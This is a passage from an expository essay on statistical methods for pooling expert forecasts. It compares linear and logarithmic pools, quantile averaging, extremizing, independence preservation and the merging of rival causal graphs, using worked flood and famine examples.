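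All this assumes that the experts are well calibrated, and the two flood camps can't both be well calibrated. If they were, each camp's typical error over many forecasts would be 0.5 m, and their forecasts would typically differ by no more than 1 m. A gap of 6 m could occur in at most 1 forecast in 36. Unless this flood is a rare exception, at least one camp's model is badly wrong. The pool is wide because nobody knows which, so it would be a mistake to narrow it because of Hora's theorem.

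Real experts also tend to be overconfident. Hartley (2020), in *Bayesian hierarchical modelling for structured expert judgement*, found marked overconfidence when he reanalyzed elicitation studies in fields including healthcare and volcanology. The extra width of a linear pool can help offset this. Hora found that an equal-weight pool of overconfident experts could be better calibrated than its members. In his data from training exercises, most of the gain came with the first five or six experts. But the review *Forecast combinations* (2022) notes that a pool may stay overconfident if its members are overconfident and too alike, as ten people from one camp would be.

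### What the corrections do to two camps

Statisticians have proposed several ways to narrow a linear pool. The spread-adjusted pool squeezes or stretches each expert's curve around its own median by a common factor, then averages. The beta-transformed pool averages first, then passes the pool's cumulative probability $F(x)$, its probability of a value no higher than $x$, through a flexible curve:

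$$G(x) = B_{\alpha,\beta}\big(F(x)\big)$$

$B_{\alpha,\beta}$ is the cumulative distribution function of the beta distribution on the range from 0 to 1. Setting $\alpha=\beta=1$ leaves the pool unchanged, while equal values above 1 move probability from the tails toward the pool's median.

Gneiting and Ranjan tested both corrections in a simulation in which three well-calibrated forecasters shared one piece of information and each had another of their own. The ordinary linear pool's records had a variance of 0.066, well short of 0.083. The spread-adjusted pool reached 0.081 and the beta-transformed pool 0.084. The uncorrected pool was too wide but still scored better than any single forecaster.

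Neither correction fills the trough in the flood example. A spread adjustment of 0.78, the factor fitted in the simulation, narrows both peaks but leaves them at 2 m and 8 m. A beta transform with both parameters at 1.5, close to the fitted values, raises the probability of a flood between 4 m and 6 m from 0.00003 to 0.00004. Both methods need past forecasts with known outcomes to set their parameters, as *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) notes for the beta transform. A weather service has thousands of such forecasts, but the town is asking about a single event, the highest flood it will ever face.

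Averaging quantiles puts most of the probability on flood levels that both camps consider very unlikely. A quantile is the value below which a given share of a distribution lies, so the median is the 50% quantile. The analyst averages the experts' flood levels at each probability, instead of their probabilities at each flood level. Camp A's 10th percentile is 1.4 m and camp B's is 7.4 m, so the combined 10th percentile is 4.4 m. Doing the same for the other quantiles gives a single bell curve centered on 5 m with a standard deviation of 0.5 m. It assigns about 95% probability to the range from 4 m to 6 m, to which each camp gave 1 chance in 30,000.

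Taylor and Meng report mixed evidence on whether averaging quantiles or averaging probabilities gives better forecasts. Averaging quantiles did better in some economic surveys, but Roger Cooke and his colleagues found averaging probabilities noticeably more accurate across many studies of expert judgment, and they warn that averaging quantiles understates uncertainty. Taylor and Meng propose a compromise between the two methods and use past data to set the balance. When they combined two normal curves three standard deviations apart, the result kept both peaks only if the compromise was very close to averaging probabilities.

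A narrower curve in the middle may well be an improvement when experts share a model and differ only slightly. But for the flood camps, it is a confident forecast of a level that both had nearly ruled out. The logarithmic pool produces exactly the same curve.

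## Why does a logarithmic pool put its confidence in the middle?

The logarithmic pool multiplies the experts' densities, so it gives most of the probability to values that no expert rules out very strongly. Camp A's density peaks at 2 m, but 2 m is 12 standard deviations from camp B's center, so camp B's density there is e⁻⁷² of its peak. At 5 m, which is six standard deviations from both centers, each density is e⁻¹⁸ of its peak. The square root of the two densities' product is e⁻³⁶ at 2 m and e⁻¹⁸ at 5 m, so the pooled density is about 66 million times higher at 5 m than at camp A's best guess.

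Both camps consider 5 m nearly impossible, but each considers the other's estimate far less likely still.

### Deriving the pool of two normal curves

The calculation is easiest with precision, which is one divided by the variance: $\tau_i = 1/\sigma_i^2$. Apart from a constant, the logarithm of a normal density is $-\tfrac12\tau_i(x-\mu_i)^2$. The logarithmic pool averages these logarithms:

$$\log p(x) = -\tfrac12\sum_i w_i\tau_i(x-\mu_i)^2 + c = -\tfrac12\,\tau(x-\mu)^2 + c'$$

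$$\tau = \sum_i w_i\tau_i, \qquad \mu = \frac{\sum_i w_i\tau_i\mu_i}{\tau}$$

Multiplying out the squares and collecting the terms in $x^2$ and $x$ gives the second form, which is the logarithm of another normal density. That density's precision is the weighted average of the experts' precisions. Its mean is an average of their means in which more precise experts count for more.

Each flood camp's distribution has a standard deviation of 0.5 m and therefore a precision of 4, and the pool has the same precision. The pool's mean is (0.5 × 4 × 2 + 0.5 × 4 × 8) / 4 = 5 m. This is the same narrow bell curve that averaging quantiles gave, with a standard deviation of 0.5 m and about 95% of its probability between 4 m and 6 m. *Bayesian Inference for the Weights in Logarithmic Pooling* (Carvalho, Villela and colleagues, 2023) shows that similar averaging works throughout the exponential family,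 a large class of distributions that includes the normal.

The distance between the camps doesn't appear in the formula for $\tau$, so the pool would be just as narrow if they were 60 m apart. Their disagreement goes into the constant $c'$, which rescaling removes. Before rescaling, the area under the flood pool's curve is e⁻¹⁸, or about 1 in 66 million, whereas two identical curves would give an area of one. An analyst who uses a logarithmic pool should report that area, because the final curve doesn't show it.

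Equal weights don't give the camps equal influence if one is more precise. If camp B's standard deviation were 1 m, the pool's mean would drop to 3.2 m and its standard deviation would be 0.63 m. Giving camp A more influence is reasonable if its narrow curve reflects better knowledge, but the pool would also give more influence to an overconfident camp.

A density is log-concave if its logarithm never bends upward. Such densities, which include the normal, can't have two separate peaks. Carvalho and colleagues prove more generally that if every expert's density is log-concave, the logarithmic pool is too, for any weights, and that no other pooling rule guarantees this.

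The result for the flood camps also depends on the far tails of their curves, which facilitators rarely ask about. A few elicited percentages may fit a normal curve and a Student t curve about equally well. The t curve has a similar shape near its center, but it falls off more slowly and isn't log-concave. If each camp's curve is a Student t with four degrees of freedom and a scale of 0.5 m, each camp gives the range from 4 m to 6 m a 0.7% chance. Their logarithmic pool then has peaks near 2.2 m and 7.8 m, and it gives that range about 12% instead of the 95% that results from normal curves.

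### One expert's zero

If any expert with a positive weight gives a value zero probability, the product is zero there, whatever the others think. Allard, in slides on combining probabilities, calls this 0/1 forcing and notes that the linear pool lacks it. Carvalho and colleagues point out that one expert can rule out a large part of the range for the whole pool, and that an expert who is certain of one exact value imposes it on the pool. If camp A ruled out everything above 4 m and camp B everything below 6 m, the product would be zero everywhere, and the logarithmic pool wouldn't exist.

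A very small probability has a similar effect. Suppose ten experts give an event a 50% chance and an eleventh gives it one in a million. With equal weights, the logarithmic pool gives the event a 22% chance. If the eleventh expert says one in a trillion, the pooled probability falls to 7.5%. The linear pool gives about 45% in both cases.

This sensitivity helps when the extreme expert knows something the others don't, as in Neyman's example of the monster, where each expert had looked under one bed. But an extreme probability can also come from a model that its user takes for granted. Suppose camp A puts the chance that a flood will overtop a 5 m wall at one in a billion, and camp B puts it at 99%. The linear pool is 49.5% and the logarithmic pool is about 0.03%. If camp A had said one in a thousand, the logarithmic pool would have been 24%. No flood record is long enough to distinguish one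 in a billion from one in a thousand, but the council might build a higher wall at 24% and not at 0.03%.

### Pooling before or after new evidence

The main theoretical argument for the logarithmic pool concerns how pooled beliefs change with new evidence. Suppose everyone receives the same evidence and agrees on its likelihood $L(x)$, the probability of seeing that evidence if the true value is $x$. Each expert updates by Bayes' rule, multiplying their density by $L(x)$ and rescaling. The analyst can pool these updated densities, or pool the original densities and then update the result. If both orders give the same answer, the pooling rule is externally Bayesian, a term from Albert Madansky's work in 1964.

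Dietrich and List give a short proof that the logarithmic pool has this property. Pooling the updated densities gives, before rescaling,

$$\prod_i \big(p_i(x)L(x)\big)^{w_i} = L(x)^{w_1+\cdots+w_n}\prod_i p_i(x)^{w_i} = L(x)\prod_i p_i(x)^{w_i}$$

The weights sum to one, so the likelihood enters exactly once, just as it does when the analyst pools first.

Genest (1984), in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups*, proved that under certain regularity conditions the logarithmic pool is the only externally Bayesian formula. Genest, McConway and Schervish (1986), in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*, described every externally Bayesian rule. Dietrich and List note that these rules include geometric pools whose weights depend on the experts' opinions. Excluding those pools takes extra technical conditions, which Dietrich and List don't find compelling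 in themselves.

Dietrich (2021) extends the argument to groups that also have to make decisions. Under two mild conditions, a group that maximizes expected utility and updates by Bayes' rule, as a rational individual would, must average its members' values linearly and their beliefs geometrically. If it averages the beliefs linearly as well, it can still maximize expected utility at any one time, but it won't update by Bayes' rule.

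The order of pooling and updating can matter a lot. Suppose a geologist finds old flood debris in the valley, and both camps agree that such a find is ten times as likely if the highest flood exceeds 5 m. If each camp updates separately, the curves barely change, because camp A's chance of a flood above 5 m rises only from about one in a billion to ten in a billion, and camp B was already sure. A linear pool of the updated curves still has two equal peaks. If the analyst pools first and then updates, camp B's peak ends up with 91% of the probability, and the mean moves from 5 m to about 7.5 m. Dietrich and List warn that when the order matters, somebody can influence the result by choosing when to disclose information.

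The logarithmic pool avoids that problem, since the debris moves its mean from 5 m to about 5.3 m in either order. But the find is much better evidence for camp B's model than for camp A's, so it should increase camp B's weight. Updating the linear pool does this, because Bayes' rule multiplies each camp's weight by the probability of the find under its model, whereas the logarithmic pool keeps its weights at one half. External Bayesianity is therefore attractive for experts who deserve the same weights whatever the evidence, but rival models should gain or lose weight as evidence arrives.

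### Merging outcomes before or after pooling

The linear pool has a different consistency property, called marginalization. An analyst gets the same answer whether they merge detailed outcomes into broader ones before or after pooling. Dietrich and List report that Kevin McConway proved in 1981 that a pool has this property exactly when the pooled probability of an event depends only on the experts' probabilities for that event.

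The logarithmic pool lacks this property. The two routes differed by only about one percentage point in the example of heavy and light rain, but they differ far more for the flood camps. The logarithmically pooled curve gives a 2.3% chance that the highest flood will stay below 4 m. Taking each camp's own chance first and then pooling them logarithmically gives about 4 in a million, although Camp A is more than 99.99% sure that the flood will stay below that level. The linear pool gives 50% by both routes.

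No reasonable rule both has the marginalization property and is externally Bayesian. Genest showed in 1984 that the two properties together lead to a pool that ignores every opinion but one. When there are more than two outcomes, only linear pools have the marginalization property and respect unanimous opinions. A linear pool is externally Bayesian for all opinions and all evidence only if one expert has all the weight.

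### Two ways to be close to the experts

Both pools are the best possible summary of the experts' distributions, but by different measures. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from a distribution $p$ to a distribution $q$ is

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \int p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,dx$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence is zero if $p$ and $q$ are identical, and becomes very large if $q$ gives almost no probability to values that are likely under $p$. It isn't symmetric, and Abbas (2009), in *A Kullback-Leibler View of Linear and Log-Linear Pools*, uses this asymmetry to set up a scoring system under which the linear and logarithmic pools are optimal.

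The linear pool minimizes the weighted average of $D(p_i\,\|\,q)$, the divergence from each expert to the pool, which heavily penalizes a pool that gives almost no probability to something an expert expects. The logarithmic pool minimizes the weighted average of $D(q\,\|\,p_i)$, the divergence from the pool to each expert, which heavily penalizes putting probability where an expert has almost none.

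| Pool of the two flood camps | Average divergence from camps to pool | Average divergence from pool to camps |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.7 | 35.3 |
| Logarithmic | 18 | 18 |

Each peak of the linear pool is 12 standard deviations from one camp's center, which explains its average divergence of 35.3. The logarithmic pool's single peak in the middle is only six standard deviations from both centers, and its average of 18, though still very large, is the lowest any distribution can have in that column. Abbas also proposes a measure of how well a pool represents its experts, and readers could see from such a measure that the best available compromise fits neither camp.

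The first column is the relevant one if the town's worst mistake would be to overlook a flood that one camp expects. A town that mainly wanted to avoid predicting anything a camp considers absurd would use the second, but in this example no distribution can avoid this for both camps.

### Averaging quantiles also fills the middle

The quantile average matches the logarithmic pool in the flood example only because the two camps' curves are equally wide. Each quantile of a normal curve is the mean plus a fixed number of standard deviations, so averaging quantiles averages the means and the standard deviations. It doesn't give a more precise expert extra influence. If camp B's standard deviation were 1 m, the quantile average would be centered on 5 m with a standard deviation of 0.75 m, while the logarithmic pool would be centered on 3.2 m.

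In quantile averaging, an expert can't rule out a value by giving it zero probability, because doing so only shifts the averaged quantiles. The method also puts probability between the experts' estimates more reliably than the logarithmic pool does. With the Student t curves, the logarithmic pool has two peaks, but quantile averaging still gives one peak at 5 m.

Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, proved that the quantile average has the same mean as the linear pool and a smaller variance whenever the experts differ. The quantile average also performed better than the linear pool on professional forecasts of US growth and inflation. For epidemic models, Howerton and colleagues argued in 2023 that the choice should depend on what the differences between models represent. The linear pool treats them as real uncertainty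 that the result should keep, while averaging quantiles treats them more like sampling error, which an average should remove. By that criterion, the linear pool is the right choice for the flood camps, because their 6 m gap comes from an unresolved question about a lake.

### How the geometric mean of odds performs in forecasting

For yes-or-no events, the logarithmic pool is the geometric mean of odds. Jaime Sevilla recommends it as the default in *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts* (2021), citing two large tests in which it beat both the average probability and the median.

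One test used about 850 resolved questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. It measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower scores are better. With more weight on recent forecasts, the geometric mean of odds scored 0.116, the median 0.121 and the average probability 0.122. Without that weighting, the geometric mean scored 0.130 and the average 0.138. Giving recent forecasts more weight improved accuracy more than changing the formula did, as Sevilla stresses.

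The other test, by Ville Satopää and colleagues in 2014, drew on 1,300 forecasters and 69 geopolitical questions. *Aggregating forecasts*, an earlier post by Sevilla, describes how they also extremized the result, which means raising the pooled odds to a power $d$ greater than one:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\prod_i \left(\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)^{w_i}\right)^{d}$$

This moves the probability further from 50%. The extremized version had a better Brier score than the average, the median, the plain logarithmic pool and a beta-transformed linear pool. The best value of $d$ was somewhere between 1.16 and 3.92, a wide range given how much $d$ can change a forecast.

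Extremizing makes sense when forecasters have separate evidence, like the two rain forecasters with their own instruments. Suppose three experts start from even odds and each reaches 90% on independent evidence. Each expert's evidence multiplies the odds by 9, so the combined odds are 9³, or 729 to 1, and $d=3$. If all three had read the same report, the right answer would be 90% and $d$ would be 1. Real panels usually fall between these two cases.

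Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, study a related problem for numerical forecasts. In their opening example, growth has historically averaged 3%, and three models predict 3.5%, 1.5% and −1%. The plain average is about 1.3%. Extremizing moves this average further from the historical 3% that everyone already knew. A factor of 1.5 would give 0.5%. Their theory covers forecasters whose information overlaps enough that each additional forecast adds less than the one before.

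The evidence for extremizing is less consistent than that for the geometric mean. On the Metaculus questions, extremizing by a factor of 2.5 barely changed the Brier score but worsened the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. Metaculus forecasts were underconfident before 2020 and much less so afterwards, so a factor fitted to the early years would probably have been too large later. Sevilla recommends extremizing only when a community's past forecasts have been underconfident.

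A 1978 experiment by David Seaver found little difference between the geometric mean of odds and the average probability. Sevilla suspects that its forecasts weren't extreme enough for the choice to matter.

### When those results apply to rival models

The forecasters in these tests were predicting familiar kinds of events and probably shared a rough understanding of how such events come about. Their forecasts differed largely because they had read different things or had last updated at different times. We can therefore learn little from the results about experts who disagree on how the world works.

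Sevilla makes an exception when an analyst is combining models with mutually exclusive assumptions, rather than people's all-things-considered views, and recommends averaging the probabilities. His example is a set of forecasts for transformative AI, each assuming a different technical route. A reader asked him about estimates of extinction risk that differed by many orders of magnitude, depending on which distribution was fitted to the same data. Sevilla favored the mean over the median, though he would have reported both. A high mean would show that the main uncertainty was whether the true distribution had a fat tail, so ruling that out should be the priority.

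The flood camps' curves are also of this kind, because each takes its own camp's model for granted. Suppose the camps gave all-things-considered views instead, and each allowed one chance in a billion that the other's model is right, adding the other's curve to its own with that weight. Their logarithmic pool would then have equal peaks at 2 m and 8 m, with only about 1 chance in 4,000 of a level between 4 m and 6 m. The original pool put 95% on that range only because each camp's curve allowed no chance that the other's model was right.

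With more realistic allowances, the problem becomes an ordinary forecast of whether the lake exists. If camp A gives the lake a 1% chance of existing and camp B gives it 80%, the logarithmic pool puts about 17% of its probability on camp B's peak, while a linear pool puts 40.5% there. The forecasting evidence has some bearing on which pool to use, because both camps are now giving probabilities for the same yes-or-no question. Extremizing with $d=2$ would reduce the 17% to 4%. That might be justified if the two camps had separate evidence about the lake, but not if they have studied the same maps and read them differently.

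## Does pooling keep the causal beliefs that all experts share?

Experts who disagree about how likely events are may still agree about what causes what. Both flood camps might think that rain in the valley has no effect on whether a dam high upstream fails. Both standard pooling rules can lose such a belief, even though every expert holds it.

### How a causal belief appears in the probabilities

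Two events are independent if learning that one has happened doesn't change the probability of the other. Put another way, the probability of both is the product of their separate probabilities:

$$P(XY) = P(X)\,P(Y)$$

An expert who thinks that two events don't affect each other and have no common cause will normally treat them as independent.

Events with a common cause usually aren't independent. A drought can ruin crops and dry up wells, so news of a ruined crop makes a dry well more likely. But if drought is all that connects the two, someone who already knows whether there is a drought learns nothing more about the wells from the crops. The two events are then conditionally independent given drought:

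$$P(XY \mid Z) = P(X \mid Z)\,P(Y \mid Z)$$

A chain of causes has the same property. If lack of rain leads to famine only by shrinking the harvest, anyone who knows the size of the harvest learns nothing more about famine from the rainfall.

A causal graph is a diagram of variables joined by arrows from cause to effect, with no loops. The arrows that an expert leaves out imply that some variables are independent, either unconditionally or given the values of other variables. Independence preservation requires that events which every expert judges independent, in either sense, stay independent in the pool.

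### Drought and political instability

Bradley, Dietrich and List (2014), in *Aggregating Causal Judgments*, imagine an aid agency that asks two experts about the risk of famine in a region. Both think famine comes from drought combined with political instability, and that the two causes are independent of each other, at least in the short term. They disagree only about how likely each cause is. The agency trusts them equally and averages their probabilities.

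Suppose the optimist puts the chance of drought at 10% and of instability at 20%, while the pessimist puts them at 50% and 60%. Each expert multiplies to get the chance of both, which is 2% for the optimist and 30% for the pessimist. Averaging the experts' figures gives 30% for drought, 40% for instability and 16% for both. If the events were independent in the pool, the chance of both would be 30% × 40%, or 12%. In the pool, a drought therefore raises the chance of instability from 40% to 53%, although both experts think it makes no difference.

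The size of this spurious link follows from a few lines of algebra. Let the experts' weights be $w$ and $1-w$, their probabilities of drought $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their probabilities of instability $q_1$ and $q_2$. The pooled probability of both events is

$$P(DI) = w\,p_1q_1 + (1-w)\,p_2q_2$$

and the product of the pooled probabilities is

$$P(D)P(I) = w^2p_1q_1 + w(1-w)(p_1q_2+p_2q_1) + (1-w)^2p_2q_2$$

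Since $w-w^2$ and $(1-w)-(1-w)^2$ both equal $w(1-w)$, subtracting the second line from the first leaves

$$P(DI) - P(D)P(I) = w(1-w)(p_1-p_2)(q_1-q_2)$$

In the example, the gap is 0.25 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.04, the difference between 16% and 12%. The gap is zero only if one expert has all the weight or the experts agree on the probability of at least one of the events. Otherwise, it is positive if the same expert gives the higher probability for both events, and negative if each expert gives the higher probability for one.

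With more than two experts, the gap is the weighted covariance between their answers to the two questions. This can happen to be zero, but it won't be if some experts give high probabilities on both questions and others give low ones on both. Rival models often produce that pattern, so structural disagreement tends to create large spurious links. These links matter to anyone who averages each probability in a series and then multiplies the averages, as some step-by-step models of AI risk do.

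### Checking a published example

Pennock and Wellman's *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (1999) works through a case with milder disagreement. One expert gives each of two independent events a 50% chance. The other gives the first event 80% and the second 60%. The table shows the probabilities of the four possible outcomes when the two experts are pooled with equal weights.

| Outcome | First expert | Second expert | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
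|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both events | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.365 | 0.3670 |
| Only the first | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.285 | 0.2997 |
| Only the second | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.185 | 0.1835 |
| Neither | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.165 | 0.1498 |

The paper prints 0.41 instead of 0.285 for "only the first" in the linear pool. That must be a slip, because with 0.41 the four figures add up to 1.125 instead of 1.

In the linear pool, the first event has a probability of 0.65 and the second 0.55. Their product is 0.3575, which is 0.0075 below the pooled probability that both happen, 0.365. The formula gives the same gap: 0.25 × 0.3 × 0.1. This dependence is small, but Pennock and Wellman's point is about structure more than size. A causal graph is useful because it leaves most arrows out, but a graph of the linear pool would generally need a link between every pair of events. They note that statisticians have known since at least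 1903, from Yule's work, that averaging two distributions can hide an independence they share.

### How general the failure is

The failure can also occur with unequal weights. A linear pool is guaranteed to preserve independence only if one expert has all the weight, which makes the pooled distribution identical to that expert's.

Christian Genest and Carl Wagner proved a much broader result in 1987. It covers any rule in which, before rescaling, the pooled probability of each detailed outcome depends only on the probabilities the experts give that outcome. The linear and logarithmic pools both qualify, as do most other proposed rules. If there are at least five possible outcomes, the only such rules that always preserve independence are those that copy a single expert. The theorem doesn't apply to two yes-or-no events, which have four outcomes, but it does apply to three, which have eight.

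The theorem's requirement of full independence preservation may be too strong, because it covers odd combinations, such as "famine without drought" and "instability or a good harvest", whose independence nobody would care about. Pennock and Wellman therefore tried a weaker requirement, which protects only the independence of the events that the analyst has named. They found that no rule in Genest and Wagner's class can meet even this requirement if the rule respects unanimous opinions and doesn't simply copy one expert. If the rule needn't respect unanimous opinions, the analyst can preserve every shared independence between named events by ignoring the experts and giving every outcome the same probability, but the result is useless.

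### What the logarithmic pool keeps

The logarithmic pool always keeps two events independent if they are the only two on the list. Each expert's probability for a combination is a product, so the pool is proportional to

$$\prod_i (p_iq_i)^{w_i} = \prod_i p_i^{w_i}\prod_i q_i^{w_i}$$

The first factor on the right depends only on the first event and the second only on the second, so the events are independent. In the table, the logarithmic pool gives the events probabilities of about 0.667 and 0.551, and their product equals the pool's joint probability, 0.367.

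The logarithmic pool also keeps the belief that crops and wells are connected only through drought. Pennock and Wellman prove more generally that if every expert's beliefs fit the same Markov network, the logarithmic pool fits it too. A Markov network is a diagram without arrows that links two events only if one still carries information about the other when all the other events are known.

The guarantee does not cover two independent causes of a common effect. Suppose the aid agency's experts agree that drought and instability each have a 50% chance of occurring and are independent. They also agree that famine happens only if both occur. They disagree only about the chance of famine when both occur, which one expert puts at 90% and the other at 10%.

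An equal-weight logarithmic pool over all three events cuts the chance of drought to 44% and that of instability to 44%. It also links them, because if a drought strikes, the chance of instability falls to 37.5%. To see why, take any combination of the causes and let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be the experts' chances of famine in that case. Before rescaling, adding famine to the list multiplies that combination's probability by

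$$\sqrt{f_1f_2}+\sqrt{(1-f_1)(1-f_2)}$$

This factor is 1 if the experts agree about famine and smaller if they don't. Here it is 0.6 when drought and instability both occur, and 1 otherwise. The pool therefore lowers the probability that they occur together, only because the experts disagree about whether famine would follow.

If the agency had asked only about drought and instability, the logarithmic pool would have returned the agreed 50% for each, with no link between them. The linear pool creates spurious links when experts disagree about the causes themselves, but here they agree, so it adds none.

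The Markov guarantee doesn't help because it concerns whether two events are linked when all the others, including famine, are known. Both experts think drought and instability are linked in that sense, because if a drought strikes and no famine follows, instability becomes less likely.

### Should the shared belief survive?

R. Laddaga objected in 1977 that averaging can lose judgments of independence that all the experts share. He considered this a serious defect because he thought such judgments usually come from prior theory. Lehrer and Wagner (1983) replied that only dictatorial rules would always preserve these judgments, at least if the group's probability for a claim depends only on its members' probabilities for that claim. Genest and Wagner went further and concluded from their own theorem that preserving independence is not a reasonable requirement.

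They have a point about independence in general, because some of it is accidental. Pettigrew (2016), in *On the accuracy of group credences*, shows that someone's probabilities can make two events independent even though she is certain they're connected. Suppose an expert gives instability a 40% chance without a drought. She is sure that a drought would change this chance but doesn't know in which direction, and she finds 60% and 20% equally plausible. Her overall chance of instability is then 40% with or without a drought. A formula that uses only her probabilities can't distinguish her from an expert who sees no connection, and it's hard to see why a pool should preserve this kind of independence.

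The aid agency's experts, by contrast, agree on why drought and instability are independent, as well as on the independence itself. Bradley and colleagues think pooling should preserve this kind of agreement, and they take the theorem as a reason to change the procedure. They propose that the agency first settle the causal beliefs, then pool the probabilities within the structure those beliefs imply. The agency could pool the probabilities of drought and instability separately, then multiply the results to get a 12% probability of both.

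Wagner later moved partway towards this position. In *Peer Disagreement and Independence Preservation* (2011), he still finds that preserving every shared independence under equal weights is almost always impossible, but he describes a natural method that preserves independence among any fixed, finite list of variables. An analyst who knows beforehand which independencies matter can therefore preserve them.

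When one event depends on another, pooling the pieces separately can give different results depending on which event the analyst starts with. In an example from Pennock and Wellman, the analyst averages two experts' probabilities of event A and, separately, their probabilities of B given A, which gives a 52.5% chance of B. Starting with B instead gives 63% for the same beliefs. This is a serious problem if the order is arbitrary, but less serious if the experts agree that A causes B, because then there is a reason to start with A.

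### The link as evidence about the experts

Pettigrew defends the linear pool in another way, by denying that the link contradicts anything the experts believe. Suppose a coin has either a 10% or a 90% chance of heads on every toss, and you think the two are equally likely. You know that no toss affects any other. Even so, if the first toss is heads, your probability for heads on the second should rise from 50% to 82%, because the first toss is evidence about which chance the coin has.

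On this mixture reading, the aid agency is in the same position, with the two experts in place of the two possible biases. The pessimist gives drought five times the probability that the optimist does. When a drought occurs, the pessimist's weight therefore rises from 50% to 83%, and since the pessimist thinks instability is likely, the chance of instability rises to 53%. It rises because the drought gives the agency a reason to trust the pessimist more, not because the drought causes unrest.

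Whether that makes sense depends on why the experts disagree. Suppose the optimist relies on government records that show few droughts and few riots, while the pessimist thinks the government hides both. Then each expert's two estimates are either both right or both wrong. If the records are equally likely to be accurate or false, the chance of both drought and instability is 16%, and an agency that used 12% would store too little food.

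But suppose they disagree about drought because they use different climate models, and about instability because they read the last election differently. Then an expert who is right about the climate is no more likely to be right about the election. Averaging over the four equally likely combinations of who is right on which question gives 12%. Bradley and colleagues make a related complaint about linear pools, which give an expert the same weight on every topic. The agency would do better to give climatologists more weight on rainfall and political scientists more weight on conflict.

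Even if 16% is correct, the link between politics and drought is not causal. Seeing that politics stay calm would lower the pooled chance of drought from 30% to 23%, because calm is evidence that the optimist is right. Sending mediators to calm things down wouldn't lower it, because mediation doesn't affect rainfall. Both experts know this, but readers can't infer it from the pooled probabilities alone.

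Julia Staffel objects that such updating changes the weights too abruptly. In her example, two pollsters have equally good records over long careers. One gives an event 80% and the other 20%, and it happens. Consistency with Bayes' rule requires the second pollster's weight to drop from 50% to 20% after that single miss. Pettigrew replies that a later success could restore it, and that someone unsure about a coin's bias would change their mind just as fast. But the coin comparison assumes that one pollster's figures are right throughout. That is unlikely when both pollsters have been equally accurate for years, so the sudden drop is a sign that their weights were never probabilities of being right.

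### Bets and expected accuracy

Elkin and Pettigrew give a practical argument for preserving independence. Bill and Sue disagree about the bias of a coin and the chance of rain, but both consider the toss and the weather independent. They sell four bets, each paying $1,000 on a different combination of heads or tails with rain or no rain. They price two of the bets by averaging their probabilities for the combination, and the other two by multiplying their average probabilities for the coin and the weather. The two methods give different prices, so a bookmaker who can choose which two bets are priced each way can buy all four for $947.50 and collect $1,000 whatever happens.

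The loss comes from using both methods at once. Bill and Sue would be safe if they always used the averaged combinations or always multiplied. Pettigrew made much the same reply to an earlier version of the argument in 2016, saying that the group has no reason to treat the product as a fair price. The bets therefore show that a group has to choose one method, but not which one. In this case multiplying seems better, because a coin landing heads is hardly a reason to trust Sue's weather forecast.

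Pettigrew's own argument for the linear pool is about accuracy. He proves that if a group's probabilities aren't a linear pool of its members' probabilities, there is a linear pool that every member expects to be more accurate. For example, both experts would expect a linear pool that gives the pessimist about 55% of the weight to be more accurate than the agency's 12% solution, as measured by the Brier score over the four combinations of drought and instability. In that pool, the chance of both events is about 17%.

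The experts agree that drought and instability are independent, but they also all prefer a distribution that links the two. The agency can't respect both agreements with a single distribution unless it adopts one expert's view. Pettigrew thinks the agency should follow the preference, since a group's probabilities can't share every feature of its members' probabilities anyway. If three people give an event 20%, 40% and 50%, they all agree that its probability isn't 21%, yet nobody would object to the group settling on 21%. That is a good reply to someone who wants to preserve every agreement, but a shared belief about what causes famine is more worth preserving than a shared rejection of 21%.

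Keeping a list of the experts' distributions, without averaging them, is the only method in Elkin and Pettigrew's survey that passes the test of independence without copying one expert. Adding all the possible averages to the list would bring the spurious links back. A drawback of keeping the list is that wild opinions stay on it with the rest. For the aid agency, the list would contain two probabilities of drought and instability occurring together, 2% and 30%, and neither expert's distribution would link the two events.

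## Can rival causal diagrams be merged into one?

Bradley and colleagues want the aid agency to settle what causes what before it pools any probabilities. That was easy when the experts agreed on the causes of famine and differed only about how likely each cause was. But experts often draw different causal graphs, and then the agency has to combine the graphs first.

In one of the paper's examples, three experts agree that rainfall affects crop yields and that crop yields affect famine, but they disagree about political conflict.

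| Expert | What political conflict directly affects |
|---|---|
| 1 | Famine |
| 2 | Crop yields, because fighting disrupts farming |
| 3 | Crop yields, and also famine, because fighting disrupts food distribution |

The agency could take a vote on each arrow. Experts 1 and 3 drew an arrow from conflict to famine, and Experts 2 and 3 drew one from conflict to crop yields, so a majority accepts both. The result is Expert 3's graph, which seems sensible.

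### How a vote can produce a loop

Now suppose the agency consults three other experts. They all draw an arrow from rainfall to crop yields, but they disagree about the rest.

| Expert | Chain of causes |
|---|---|
| 4 | Crop yields → famine → conflict |
| 5 | Famine → conflict → crop yields |
| 6 | Conflict → crop yields → famine |

Each of the three arrows in these chains gets two votes out of three, so majority voting keeps them all. In the resulting graph, poor crops cause famine, famine causes conflict, and conflict causes poor crops. No expert drew a loop, and a causal graph can't contain one. The agency couldn't calculate with the graph either, because the chance of each event would ultimately depend on itself.

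Keeping only the arrows that everyone drew never creates a loop, but it can leave very few. For Experts 4 to 6, it leaves a single arrow from rainfall to crop yields. For Experts 1 to 3, it leaves rainfall → crop yields → famine, with conflict unconnected to anything. Yet all three think conflict contributes to famine by some route, so the rule removes a belief they share.

*Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) describes the same kind of inconsistency in numerical estimates. Suppose one economist expects 2 million workers to produce $50,000 each, and another expects 4 million to produce $100,000 each. Averaging their estimates gives 3 million workers producing $75,000 each, or $225 billion in total, but the average of their own totals is $250 billion.

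### The impossibility theorem

Majority voting is not the only rule with this trouble. Bradley and colleagues prove that, with three or more variables, no rule for combining causal graphs can meet all four of these conditions:

- The rule works for any set of loop-free graphs that the experts might draw.
- The combined graph never contains a loop.
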